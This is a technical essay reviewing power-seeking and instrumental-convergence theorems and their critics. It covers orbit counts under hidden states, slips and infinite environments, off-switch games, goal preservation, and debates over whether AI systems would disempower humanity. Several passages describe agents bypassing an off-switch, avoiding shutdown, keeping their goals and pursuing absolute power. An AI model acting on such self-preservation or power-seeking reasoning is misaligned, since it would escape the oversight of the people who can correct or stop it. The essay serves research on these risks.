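When the coin is hidden, the agent goes left if a has the highest reward and right if a has the lowest. Whether the orbit leans left or right therefore depends on what the agent does when a has the middle reward. If the other two rewards are 10 and 0, the agent goes left for a middle reward of 9, which is above their average, and right for a middle reward of 1. Orbits have no overall tendency to lean one way either, because multiplying all the rewards by −1 turns an orbit that leans right into one that leans left.

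The guarantee no longer holds, because the agent's options depend on what it can see. There are still two doors and three final states, but both doors now give the same lottery, so the agent has one option on each side. No swap of states turns the certainty of a into an even chance of b or c, so neither side contains a copy of the other. If each final state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, hiding the coin lowers the average of the best expected reward available in front of the doors from 2/3 to 1/2, which is also the average for a.

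If the agent never sees the coin, it makes no difference whether the coin has already landed or will be tossed later, so the example is equivalent to a fully observable MDP with a random transition behind each door. Corollary 6.14 already excludes that case, because it counts only states that the agent can reach with certainty. Hiding part of the state can therefore make the corollary inapplicable to an environment it would otherwise cover.

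The visible coin also complicates the argument, because the agent can ignore it, which adds the even lottery over b and c to the menu. Swapping a with b turns this into a lottery over a and c, which was not an option, so the swap changes the menu. We can drop the lottery for a maximiser, because it never beats the better of b and c, but it matters for some of the stranger rules that Theorem A.13 would otherwise cover. For example, an agent might find the option worth exactly the average of two others and then pick the one remaining option. This agent goes left however the rewards 10, 1 and 0 are assigned to a, b and c, although three of its four options are on the right.

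### An unreliable view of the coin

An agent may also have partial information, from a sensor that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the sensor reads the coin correctly with probability q, where q is at least 1/2. If the agent goes right, its best plan is to trust the reading, which gives it the better of b and c with probability q and the worse with probability 1 − q. With rewards 10, 9 and 0, the orbit leans right only if q is above 0.9.

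For any q below 1, we can put the two highest rewards so close together that the orbit leans left, so even a sensor that is right 99 per cent of the time can't support a claim about every orbit. The practical loss is much smaller. If the three rewards are independent uniform draws, the middle one is equally likely to lie anywhere between the lowest and the highest, so the orbit leans right with probability q. The agent goes right with probability (1 + q)/3, which rises from 1/2 for a sensor no better than chance to 2/3 for a perfect one, and is about 0.663 at q = 0.99.

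If the agent can look at the coin for free after going right, looking is optimal under every goal, not just most, because the agent can always ignore what it sees. The vote for going right then returns to 4 to 2. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to an AI and a human who share a payoff. Giving either of them more information never lowers the best payoff they can expect together, but the effect on the AI's willingness to be shut down is less simple.

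### Published results about shutdown

A limited search found no published theorem specific to POMDPs showing that most goals favour power or survival. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists three follow-ups to the original paper, none of them specific to partial observability. The two closest results are about shutdown, and neither addresses how many goals favour power or survival.

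In the game that Garber and colleagues study, an AI can act immediately, bypassing its off-switch, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve or stop it. The AI and the human may each see something the other does not. In one example, the AI wants to help delete some files by running code. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

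| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human should approve only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is 1. The pair do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This plan's expected payoff is 7/4, higher than any other's. So an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human sometimes has a reason to bypass the off-switch.

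This result covers only one set of payoffs. Its orbit contains the 24 ways of assigning the four payoffs to the four cases, with shutdown left at 0. In 8 of these arrangements, the AI bypasses the human at least sometimes under every optimal plan. In the other 16, the AI has an optimal plan under which it never does. The example therefore proves that the incentive can exist, but most goals in the orbit don't require the AI to bypass the human.

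Garber and colleagues also find that if the human's observations already contain all the useful information in the AI's, some optimal plan has the AI always defer to the human by waiting. But their counterexamples show that giving the human more information, or the AI less, doesn't always make the AI wait more often. A theorem about agents that see only part of the state would therefore have to specify what the human and the AI each see, and couldn't assume that a small improvement in the human's view makes shutdown easier.

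Nayebi's result concerns an agent that maximises a single reward in a POMDP with a shutdown action that yields 0 reward from then on. If continuing is worth more than 0 given the agent's belief, the agent does not shut down. This holds for any belief, and Nayebi notes that the argument also works if histories replace beliefs. But the conclusion follows almost immediately from the condition. An orbit-level theorem would have to establish how many goals make continuing worth more than 0, and if all rewards are negative, none do.

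### A theorem about world models

Cifuentes proves something different, but with a method that handles imperfect agents and hidden states together. The proof builds on a 2025 theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel, which shows that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, we can recover its environment's transition probabilities from its choices. Their proof assumed a deterministic agent that sees the state, and Cifuentes removes both assumptions.

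The environment is finite, and every state can be reached from every other. Goals are sequences such as "take this action in this state, then arrive in that one", and sequences can be joined by "or". Performance is measured by the probability of achieving the goal, with no reward or discounting. The agent need not be optimal, but for every goal up to a given length, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

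To estimate the probability p that an action in state s leads to s′, we offer the agent two bets on the next n times it takes that action there. One bet is that at most k of them lead to s′, and the other is that more than k do. The agent chooses its bet with its first move. As k increases, the first bet becomes easier to win, and the agent switches to it when k is close to np.

An agent that randomises can hedge, so its first move reveals less. Theorem 2 limits how much it can hedge. If one bet wins with probability 1/2 + ε, the agent has to choose it with probability at least

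1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε).

When δ = 0.2, the agent must choose the likelier bet more often than not once that bet's chance of winning exceeds 0.625. When δ reaches 1/2, the agent can toss a fair coin every time and reveal nothing, so the theorem requires δ < 1/2. The error in the estimate of p is then at most

√(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For p = 0.35, δ = 0.2 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.023.

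Theorem 3 gives the same bound when the agent receives only observations, even if all the states look alike. To pursue the goals in the proof, the agent needs to know which bet is likelier to win, but not which state it is in. After its first move, it can act at random and will still take the chosen action in s as often as the bet requires. Hiding the state can't raise the best probability of success, and acting at random after the first move achieves it, so that probability is unchanged.

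The definition of a bounded shortfall requires the bound to hold from every starting state, which is too strong for this setting. Suppose two states look the same, and the goal is to begin with one action in the first state and a different action in the second. From either state, some policy succeeds with certainty. But a single policy must choose its first action with the same probabilities in both states, so it succeeds with probability at most 1/2 in at least one of them, and no agent with δ < 1/2 meets the definition. The proof uses only one fixed starting state, so the definition only needs to require the bound there.

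### What a power-seeking theorem could borrow

The bounded shortfall is the easiest part to reuse. Suppose no reward is negative, and let r < 1 be the best value available on the left divided by the best available on the right. If an agent's expected reward is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, it goes left with probability at most δ/(1 − r), because going left loses at least a fraction 1 − r of the best value. If the rewards at the fork with a visible coin are 1 at a, 10 at b and 0 at c, an agent with δ = 0.1 goes left at most about 11 per cent of the time.

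This bound is useless when the two sides are nearly equal, and near-ties caused the same difficulty for value iteration. With 9 at a, 10 at b and 0 at c, the same agent can go left every time, because 9 is only 10 per cent short of 10. Cifuentes avoids the problem by choosing the goals and adjusting k until one bet is clearly better. An orbit count has to include the near-ties too, so a power-seeking theorem of this kind would need one of the earlier repairs, either a minimum gap or symmetric mistakes.

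The step from visible to hidden states could also be useful because it identifies goals for which hiding the state does not reduce the reward an agent can get. Suppose the agent behind the two doors can recognise the room it enters and go back if it is the wrong one. It can then reach either b or c with certainty in at most two tries. If only the long-run average reward counts, the detour does not matter, so right again beats left 4 to 2 in every orbit with three different rewards, even though the agent never sees the coin before choosing a door. With discounting, the detour reduces the agent's return, and an orbit whose two highest rewards are close together can favour left. Cifuentes similarly warns that a time penalty might make Theorem 3 false.

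The result also depends on whether goals refer to states or to observations. In Theorem 3, goals refer to true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it has done so. Cifuentes points out that if all the states look alike and goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know anything about the transitions, and leaves open what one could recover in general. Likewise, in the fork, if b and c look identical and the reward depends only on what the agent sees, the extra state on the right makes no difference, whether or not the agent can see the coin. The same was true when the agent cared only about which way it turned.

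## What changes when the environment is irregular or infinite?

A hidden coin can turn a choice between final states into a choice between lotteries. Chance in the environment does the same to an agent that sees everything. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can make the similarity requirement of Theorem 6.13 hard to meet, and they ask for later work on "almost similar" sets of long-run patterns. They don't define the phrase. The natural reading is that some swap of states takes one set of patterns to within a small distance of part of the other, and that the tendency should then survive more or less intact. Whether it does depends on where the mishaps lead and on how close together the rewards are. (The worked examples and arguments below are unpublished hand calculations, except where they come from a named source.)

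### Why chance spoils exact copies

An exact copy needs the same probabilities on both sides. An option that leads to b with probability 0.9 and to d with probability 0.1 matches only options whose outcomes also have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and probabilities estimated from data will hardly ever match exactly.

Turner and colleagues point out that many environments in reinforcement learning are regular. For example, a robot that can move freely among three similar rooms has three similar sets of long-run patterns, one for each room. But if a loose floorboard in the third room permanently traps the robot one time in a thousand, that room's set is no longer an exact copy of the others.

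Randomness matters for Theorem 6.13 only if it affects where the agent ends up. If a door jams three times in ten and the robot can keep trying, the robot will eventually get through with certainty, and the delay doesn't change its long-run average reward.

### A slip into a fourth state

Suppose going left leads to a, and going right lets the agent choose b or c. On the right, however, the agent slips with probability 0.1 and ends up in a fourth state, d. It stays wherever it arrives, and only the reward there counts. Write M for the better of the rewards at b and c. Going right is better when

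0.9 × M + 0.1 × R(d) > R(a).

Without slips, the agent never reaches d, and in every orbit with four different rewards, going right is better for 16 of the reward assignments and going left is better for the other 8. The table shows the effect of the slip when the rewards are 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 0.

| Reward at d | Without slips | With slips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | right 4, left 2 | right 4, left 2 |
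| 9.9 | right 4, left 2 | right 4, left 2 |
| 9.8 | right 4, left 2 | right 4, left 2 |
| 0 | right 4, left 2 | right 0, left 6 |
| All arrangements | right 16, left 8 | right 12, left 12 |

When d has the 0, going right is worth at most 9 and a is worth at least 9.8, so the agent goes left in all six of those arrangements.

A 12-to-12 tie still satisfies the bare claim that at least as many goals favour right as favour left. Changing the 9.9 to 9.99 makes even that claim false, because 14 goals then favour left and only 10 favour right. The two goals that switch are the arrangements with 9.99 at a and 9.8 at d, where going right is worth only 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9.8 = 9.98.

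Going right nevertheless seeks more POWER in that orbit. If all 24 arrangements are equally likely, POWER is about 9.71 on the right and 7.45 on the left. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER and the chance that an action is optimal can favor different actions because that chance behaves like a median, whereas POWER is a mean. Here, going right is worse by about 1 at most, but better by nearly 10 when *a* is assigned the 0.

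### How small does the slip have to be?

For a slip with probability ε, the value of going right minus the value of going left is

(M − R(a)) − ε × (M − R(d)).

The first bracket is the comparison without slips. The second term is the loss from the slip, which can't exceed ε times the range of the rewards. If every gap between two rewards is larger than that, the slip doesn't change which action is better under any arrangement. With rewards of 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 0, this means the slip must be below 1 per cent. Between 1 and 2 per cent, right is better under 14 arrangements and worse under 10. Between 2 and 50 per cent, the split is 12 to 12.

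No slip is small enough to preserve the original vote in every orbit, because we can always choose rewards that are closer together. Turner expects continuity, and sketched a reason in an online comment. If rewards are independent uniform draws, a small change in the transitions should only slightly change the probability that an action is optimal, so the vote should stay the same in most orbits. This example supports his argument. Under such draws, right is better with probability 2/3 − ε/6, which is 0.65 for a slip of 0.1. The gaps between rewards are wide enough to guarantee the original vote with probability (1 − 3ε)², or about 49 per cent for a slip of 0.1, 94 per cent for 0.01 and 99.4 per cent for 0.001. As with value iteration, though, a result that allows exceptions no longer covers every orbit.

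A very noisy agent is less sensitive to this. In the orbit of 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 0, a Boltzmann agent with temperature 20 favours right in all 24 arrangements, with or without the slip.

### When the slip leads to a

Now suppose that a slip on the right lands the agent in a instead of d. Going right is then worth 0.9 × M + 0.1 × R(a), which exceeds R(a) exactly when M does. The vote is therefore 16 to 8 in every orbit with four different rewards, for any slip probability below 100 per cent. But there is no exact copy, because no swap turns the certainty of a into a lottery with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The misses in the ten-step fork left the count of attempts unchanged because they also led to a.

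The vote doesn't change because all three options include at least a 0.1 chance of a, which cancels when we compare them. This leaves a 0.9 chance of a for the option on the left, and a 0.9 chance of b for one option on the right and of c for the other, and those do match. A theorem that removed the shared part first would cover this case. It would not cover a case where the left branch had a second final state, a′, because going to a′ includes no chance of a.

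Distance from an exact copy is thus a poor predictor of what happens. A slip of 0.5 into a changes no votes, even though it is far from an exact copy, while a slip of 0.001 into d can reverse an orbit.

An approximate theorem is still possible if it limits both how far the menu departs from exact symmetry and how close the best values on the two sides can be. If we start with an exactly symmetric menu and move at most a fraction ε of the probability in each option, the best value on each side changes by at most ε times the range of the rewards. A goal still favors the same side if the two best values originally differed by more than twice that amount, and an orbit keeps its tendency if this holds for every goal in it.

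### Infinitely many options or infinitely many outcomes

Theorem 3.6 permutes a finite list of d items but does not assume that the environment is finite. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the weights on keys, swords, torches and amulets would have at most 24 arrangements even if the game had infinitely many screens.

Turner's online announcement of the paper said that the new results require neither full observability nor a finite number of options. Turner and Tadepalli also remarked that they couldn't see how to apply the theorem to POMDPs with infinitely many states. The two statements are compatible if an option is a lottery. Theorem A.13 allows any number of lotteries, but each lottery is a list of d probabilities, one for each outcome. For example, an agent that can toss a coin of any bias at the original fork has infinitely many lotteries to choose from, but its goal still has only six arrangements.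 Proposition A.11 does require a finite number of lotteries. Neither result covers a goal that assigns separate values to infinitely many outcomes.

Turner has suggested that finite sets may be enough in practice, since a finite mind can consider only finitely many outcomes. That seems reasonable for an agent's own planning, but it is less helpful for modeling a robot whose position can vary continuously.

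### Why counting breaks down

Suppose the final states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Going left gives access to the multiples of ten, and going right gives access to all the others. The goals that assign reward 1 to one state and 0 to the rest form a single orbit. In that orbit, as many goals favor left as favor right, even though going right gives access to nine of every ten states. We can show this by pairing the first multiple of ten with the first non-multiple, the second with the second, and so on, without running out of either.

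The definition of a copy also fails. The same pairing shows that the left and right each contain a copy of the other, whereas in a finite environment a smaller set can never contain a copy of a larger one.

Even a single state, a, on the left can tie with infinitely many on the right. If all the rewards are different and the highest is 10, then infinitely many arrangements put the 10 at a, and infinitely many put it somewhere else. These two infinities are the same size, so each group has "at least a million times as many" arrangements as the other.

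The answer depends on how we number the states. If we look at the first N states and let N grow, right gets nine tenths in the original order, but left does if we list nine multiples of ten before each number that isn't one.

Continuous spaces add a further problem. Rearranging the points of a room arbitrarily can turn a smooth reward function into one that has no average, so the theory would have to restrict which rearrangements it allows.

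### What a measure would have to supply

A measure assigns a size to sets of goals, as length does to sets of points on a line. To replace counting, it has to give a size to the set F_A of goals that favour A and to the set F_B of goals that favour B. The total must be finite, or infinity minus infinity returns by another route. And the swaps in the proof must leave sizes unchanged. If n such swaps carry F_A to non-overlapping parts of F_B, then

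size(F_B) ≥ size(φ₁F_A) + ... + size(φₙF_A) = n × size(F_A).

This is the counting proof of Theorem 3.6 with "number" replaced by "size". The proof is easy to extend, but finding a suitable measure is difficult.

Geometry sometimes provides a way to compare the sizes of infinite sets of outcomes. Suppose a robot can enter either a quarter of a circular track or the other three quarters, and then stop anywhere it likes in that part. If we rotate a continuous reward function with a single highest point through every angle, the peak falls in the larger part for three quarters of the angles. Entering the larger part is therefore optimal for three times as many angles as entering the smaller part. The modeller has to decide that equal angles count equally, just as the modeller of a finite environment decides how many final states there are.

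For infinitely many numbered states, we can draw each reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. This gives a valid probability distribution that no permutation of the states changes, but it doesn't yield the nine-to-one answer. With probability 1, both the multiples of ten and the other numbers have rewards as close to 1 as we like, so neither side is better. If the left side has only finitely many states, the right side is better with probability 1.

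Other symmetric distributions have the same problem. By de Finetti's theorem, any distribution over an infinite sequence of rewards that stays the same when the rewards are permuted is a mixture of distributions with independent, identically distributed rewards. The rewards on any two infinite sets of states therefore always have the same upper limit, so neither set counts as "larger" than the other.

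### Measure-theoretic attempts

A limited search found no published version of the orbit theorems for infinitely many states. Measure-theoretic results and proposals exist, but they start from a finite list of states or outcomes.

In his dissertation, Turner compares two kinds of far-sighted agent, one that maximises average reward and one that follows policies that remain optimal as γ approaches 1. They can disagree about whether a given set of long-run patterns contains an optimal one, but only for a set of reward functions whose ordinary volume is zero. He then shows that the orbits containing these functions also have zero total volume, because there are finitely many permutations and each preserves volume. This step can fail with infinitely many states, because there are then uncountably many permutations, and uncountably many sets of zero volume can together have positive volume, just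 as a line has positive length although each of its points has none.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replaces orbits with a probability distribution over utility functions, which represents ignorance about an agent's final goals. A claim about "most goals" then becomes a claim about probability. The distribution must be symmetric, meaning that permuting the outcomes leaves it unchanged, and regular, meaning that it gives positive probability to every set of utility functions with positive volume.

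These two conditions don't solve the problem of slips. For example, we can rescale the rewards 10, 9.99, 9.8 and 0 to lie between 0 and 1, then choose a distribution that puts 99 per cent of its weight very close to the members of their orbit, divided evenly among them, and spreads the other 1 per cent uniformly. This distribution is symmetric and regular, but with a slip of 0.1 into d, going right is better with probability only about 0.42.

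An online post, *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power*, objects that nobody would ordinarily take "most" to mean a majority within each orbit. It favors a broad prior over reward distributions, under which one state has more POWER than another with probability above one half. Even with finitely many states, the space of reward distributions is infinite-dimensional. The post proves at least that the set of distributions under which one state has at least as much POWER as another is measurable, so a prior can assign it a probability.

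The post then considers two priors and rejects both. The first collapses into the single uniform distribution it started from. The second is a Dirichlet process, a standard way of drawing a random distribution, centred on the uniform one. The post calculates that this process gives any set of reward functions the same average weight as the uniform distribution does, and dismisses the result as uninteresting. But that calculation doesn't determine how often one state has more POWER than another.

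The orbit theorem gives a partial answer. Since there are finitely many states, every orbit is finite, and a prior that is symmetric across states spreads its weight evenly within each orbit. If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state therefore has at least as much POWER with probability at least one half. This holds for the Dirichlet process in the post and for any other symmetric prior. The theorem doesn't show that the probability is strictly above one half, the result the author wanted.

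In the comments, the author attributes the difficulty to the lack of a uniform measure in infinitely many dimensions, since such a measure would have to be unaffected by shifts. The swapping argument requires only a measure unaffected by permutations, which is much easier to find. The author also suggests shrinking the space by treating reward functions as equivalent when they differ only in ways that don't affect the best policy, but nobody in the discussion does this.

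Discounting offers a more modest way to handle infinitely many states. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards from step 100 onwards total less than 0.0003. An agent with finitely many actions, each with finitely many possible results, can reach only finitely many states by then. We can therefore cut the environment off at that point and apply the finite theorems to what remains, if it has the right symmetry. The result carries over to the full environment for every goal whose best values on the two sides differ by more than 0.0003. For goals with a smaller difference, the better side can still change, as it did with the slips.

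## Does a result about most goals predict what one agent will do?

Not without further assumptions. An orbit count is a fact about a list of goals, and any particular agent has only one of them. To predict what that agent will do, someone has to say how likely it is to have each goal and what kind of thing its goals rank. Either choice can cancel the tendency that the theorems prove. (The worked examples below are unpublished hand calculations, except where they come from a named source.)

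### Useful means and pursued means

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom starts from the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals and concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* calls the claim Goal Realization and the conclusion Goal Pursuit. It adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the stronger claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue such means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's future depends on this last claim.

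Goal Realization doesn't establish Goal Pursuit, because agents want more than one thing. Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure.

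One answer is that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent than for people. Gallow objects that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so the claim that the drawbacks will be small is a claim about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open. This objection applies to only half of the answer, because the chance of failure doesn't depend on the agent's desires in the same way, and a more capable agent should fail less often.

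An argument that power-seeking leads to catastrophe needs a further premise. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about people elsewhere. Whether a little concern is enough depends on what the agent could gain. If it counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 100 and each unit of some product as a gain of 1, it will hold back when 50 units are at stake but not when 1,000 are. Thorstad calls this rapid swamping, and he sees no good argument that training will produce it. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models understand the unstated limits on what people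 ask for, but weaker evidence about what a model would do when acting on such a goal.

### The case against the 2021 model

Thorstad argues that the results of Turner and colleagues support the wrong premise, because they concern shutdown, and an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone. The 2021 paper only conjectures the further step to disempowerment: when the discount rate is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad considers two arguments for this conjecture and objects to both. An agent might take resources to keep its options open, but removing humans could also close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent might also take resources because it seeks POWER, but POWER measures only how well an agent can achieve its own goals, which might be something like saving the whales.

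Gaining power is different from disempowering others, though the difference shrinks when goals conflict. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they will all accept whatever toppings anyone suggests. Each friend has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring, one person has the power to get a topping only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal.

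Thorstad's next objection replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, where the agent only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most goals favour entering it. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter, designers have an easy fix and the threat won't last. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them alike, then counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

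The second half of the dilemma is more plausible, but it doesn't rule out all counting. We could count outcomes as distinct only when they differ in value under the agent's goal. If every kind of sheep-counting has the same value, Dreamland contains one outcome, however many states the modeller draws. Outside Dreamland, the same rule excludes most differences between the futures in which an agent survives, if that agent cares only about the number of paperclips. Counting this way requires information about the agent's goals, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to require none.

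Thorstad's last objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". He takes an environment from the 2021 paper in which the agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, and gives its eight states the values 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with the 3 at shutdown. These values can be arranged in 1,680 distinct ways. If only long-run average reward counts, shutdown is the single best choice in 321 of them, about 19 per cent. But this agent maximises the values it has, so it shuts down. The other arrangements matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he denies that mere luck kept him from having these values reversed.

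The comparison with people favours Thorstad's side, because we have long experience of how human upbringing turns out. For a new kind of agent, someone has to show that training has the same effect. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its training data and capacity for moral learning are far from perfect. He may be right, but that is also a judgement made before the evidence is available.

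### Desires drawn at random

Gallow asks what follows if an agent's desires are effectively random. His agent, Sia, assigns a number to each way the world might turn out and maximises the expected value of that number. The numbers are independent and have the same mean, and each is distributed symmetrically around it. Gallow also assumes that the description of a world includes what Sia did, so two different acts cannot lead to the same world. He calls decisions described this way "grand world" decisions.

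If desires are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the odds in a one-off choice between two acts are exactly even, whatever the acts are. At the fork with the hidden coin, for example, most of the orbit of 10, 9 and 0 favors left, but an equal share of its mirror image, the orbit of 10, 1 and 0, favors right, and the distribution gives both orbits equal weight. So if Sia's only decision is whether to shut down, random desires give no reason to expect one choice over the other.

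Biases appear when there are more than two acts or when later choices follow. Gallow finds three of them. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the numbers come from a normal distribution, the expected value of an act varies in proportion to

‖P‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + ...),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This is 1 for an act with a certain result and falls as the probability spreads out. Averaging over many worlds pulls an act's value towards the mean, so it is less likely to be the best on offer (and also less likely to be the worst). Suppose one act leads to a single world, another to an even chance of two worlds, and a third to an even chance of four. Sia chooses them with probability 38, 33 and 29 per cent respectively. Gallow also proves that no act is ever hopeless: with n acts available, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1),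 which is 25 per cent for three acts.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. If she keeps them, she can choose between *a* and *b* later, whereas if she changes them, her new self will certainly choose *a*. Getting *a* with her old desires differs from getting it with new ones, so there are three possible worlds, and two of them require keeping the old desires. She therefore keeps them with probability 2/3, as at the fork and for the same reason. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the general principle behind this, arguing that an agent need not be irrational for abandoning its goal. That argument doesn't directly target Gallow's calculation, which only concerns which option Sia ranks higher before she changes.

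The remaining bias is towards acts that lead to more choices. Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. With five prizes, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5, because four of the five prizes come later. This agrees with the orbit theorems. But Gallow warns that a bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival. Suppose instead that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. With at most two rounds and normally distributed desires, she plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time. The example stipulates that the safe option leaves her with no further choices, whereas in most situations a living agent has more choices to make, but it does show that the bias comes from the number of choices.

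Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, technology or greater intelligence. If Sia enhanced her own mind, she might even leave more to chance, since she can't foresee what she would do afterwards. In an online discussion, a reader asked about acts that open up more plans but make each of them less predictable. Gallow replied that the two biases oppose each other and that he had no idea which would be stronger. In one small case, the effect of having more plans is stronger. If Sia can choose either one certain outcome or one of two plans that could each lead to any of four outcomes, she picks an uncertain plan with probability 0.60. The probability would be 0.67 if both plans had certain outcomes.

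The most important assumption here is that the values of different outcomes are independent. People who value one world highly usually value similar worlds highly too, and an agent probably would as well. At the fork, if the values of b and c are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the probability of going right falls from 0.67 to 0.55, and with perfect correlation it is one half. This is the Dreamland problem as a matter of degree, since extra outcomes add little to the probability when the agent sees little difference between them.

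### What it means to have more power

Tarsney gets positive results without assuming independence. His agent moves through a decision tree that branches at choices and chance events, and each path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. From any position in the tree, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries over those outcomes, and a larger set means more power. The agent maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. Its utility function is drawn from a distribution that is symmetric and regular, as defined in the previous section, and that almost never produces a function assigning every outcome the same utility.

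A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to pick the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely than not to pick the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent picks it with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. Tarsney considers four ways one set of lotteries can be larger than another.

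| The larger set... | Result |
|---|---|
| includes the smaller set and something else | strictly convergent |
| has the smaller set entirely in its interior | absolutely convergent |
| includes a relabelled copy of the smaller set and something else | weakly convergent |
| has a relabelled copy of the smaller set entirely in its interior | strictly convergent |

One set contains another in its interior if it extends beyond the other in every direction. When the stronger position's set contains the weaker position's set in this way, the agent can do slightly better from the stronger position than anything it could do from the weaker one, by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The second row therefore holds for every goal that isn't indifferent between all outcomes. It also follows that the agent would accept some small risk to reach the stronger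 position.

The third row is the closest to the orbit theorems, and Tarsney gives an example where the agent is no more likely to choose the larger set. Going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into the first of these, so going down offers a copy of that lottery and one more option. But outcome 3 has the same probability in all three lotteries, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and the two choices are equally likely.

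The original fork falls between these results. Going right offers a relabelled copy of what going left offers, but the lotteries over b and c form a line, which has no interior among all the lotteries over *a*, b and c. Only the weak result applies, although a direct count shows that the agent goes right with probability 2/3 under every permitted distribution. (Tarsney's example of an agent that turns down power of the fourth kind also uses a line, so it doesn't meet his own definition, but a small triangle would do instead.)

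### Why no ranking is complete

Tarsney proves that no single scale of power can fill such gaps by ranking every pair of positions, given two conditions. The agent must always be at least as likely to pick a position that ranks at least as high as another, and strictly more likely to pick one that ranks higher. For three outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome and then gets an even chance of the other two. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the rest.

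| Utilities of the three outcomes | Rule out the worst | Favour the best | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 | rule out |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | favour |

Reordering the outcomes doesn't change which position an agent prefers, so every member of the first orbit prefers one position and every member of the second prefers the other. An agent prefers the position that protects it from the worst outcome if its middle utility is more than a third of the way from its lowest to its highest. Below that point, it prefers the position with a better chance of the best outcome. To predict which position a random agent will choose, we therefore need to know how its utilities are distributed. POWER can rank any two states, but only given a distribution over reward functions.

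This limits how much we can predict from convergence, since nearly every real choice opens some options and closes others. Tarsney thinks we can predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is worth more to an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goals. Expected utility changes only gradually as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is worth nearly as much.

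The share of agents that would try for absolute power depends on what happens if they fail. Suppose an agent can either accept an ordinary outcome or make an attempt that succeeds with probability p. Suppose also that there are very many outcomes, with independent utilities spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so that success is worth almost 1. About (1 + p)/2 of agents make the attempt if failure leads to another ordinary outcome, but only about p of them do if it leads to the worst outcome.

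| Chance of success | Share that bid if failure is ordinary | Share that bid if failure is the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 90% |

These figures fit Tarsney's view that convergence is much less informative about agents in a world of many rivals, where even the most powerful agent can't hope for anything close to absolute power. He adds that an even chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but the even chance would have to be the probability that this particular agent seeks power, and he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems resemble random draws.

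Tarsney's results and Gallow's conflict less than they seem to. Tarsney counts survival as a gain in power because a living agent could get whatever follows its death by doing nothing. In Gallow's grand worlds, living on and doing nothing is a different outcome from dying, so neither position's lotteries include the other's. Only one of Tarsney's four relations can then apply, the one with the weak result. Whether more power is reliably attractive therefore depends on whether the agent cares how it reached its position.

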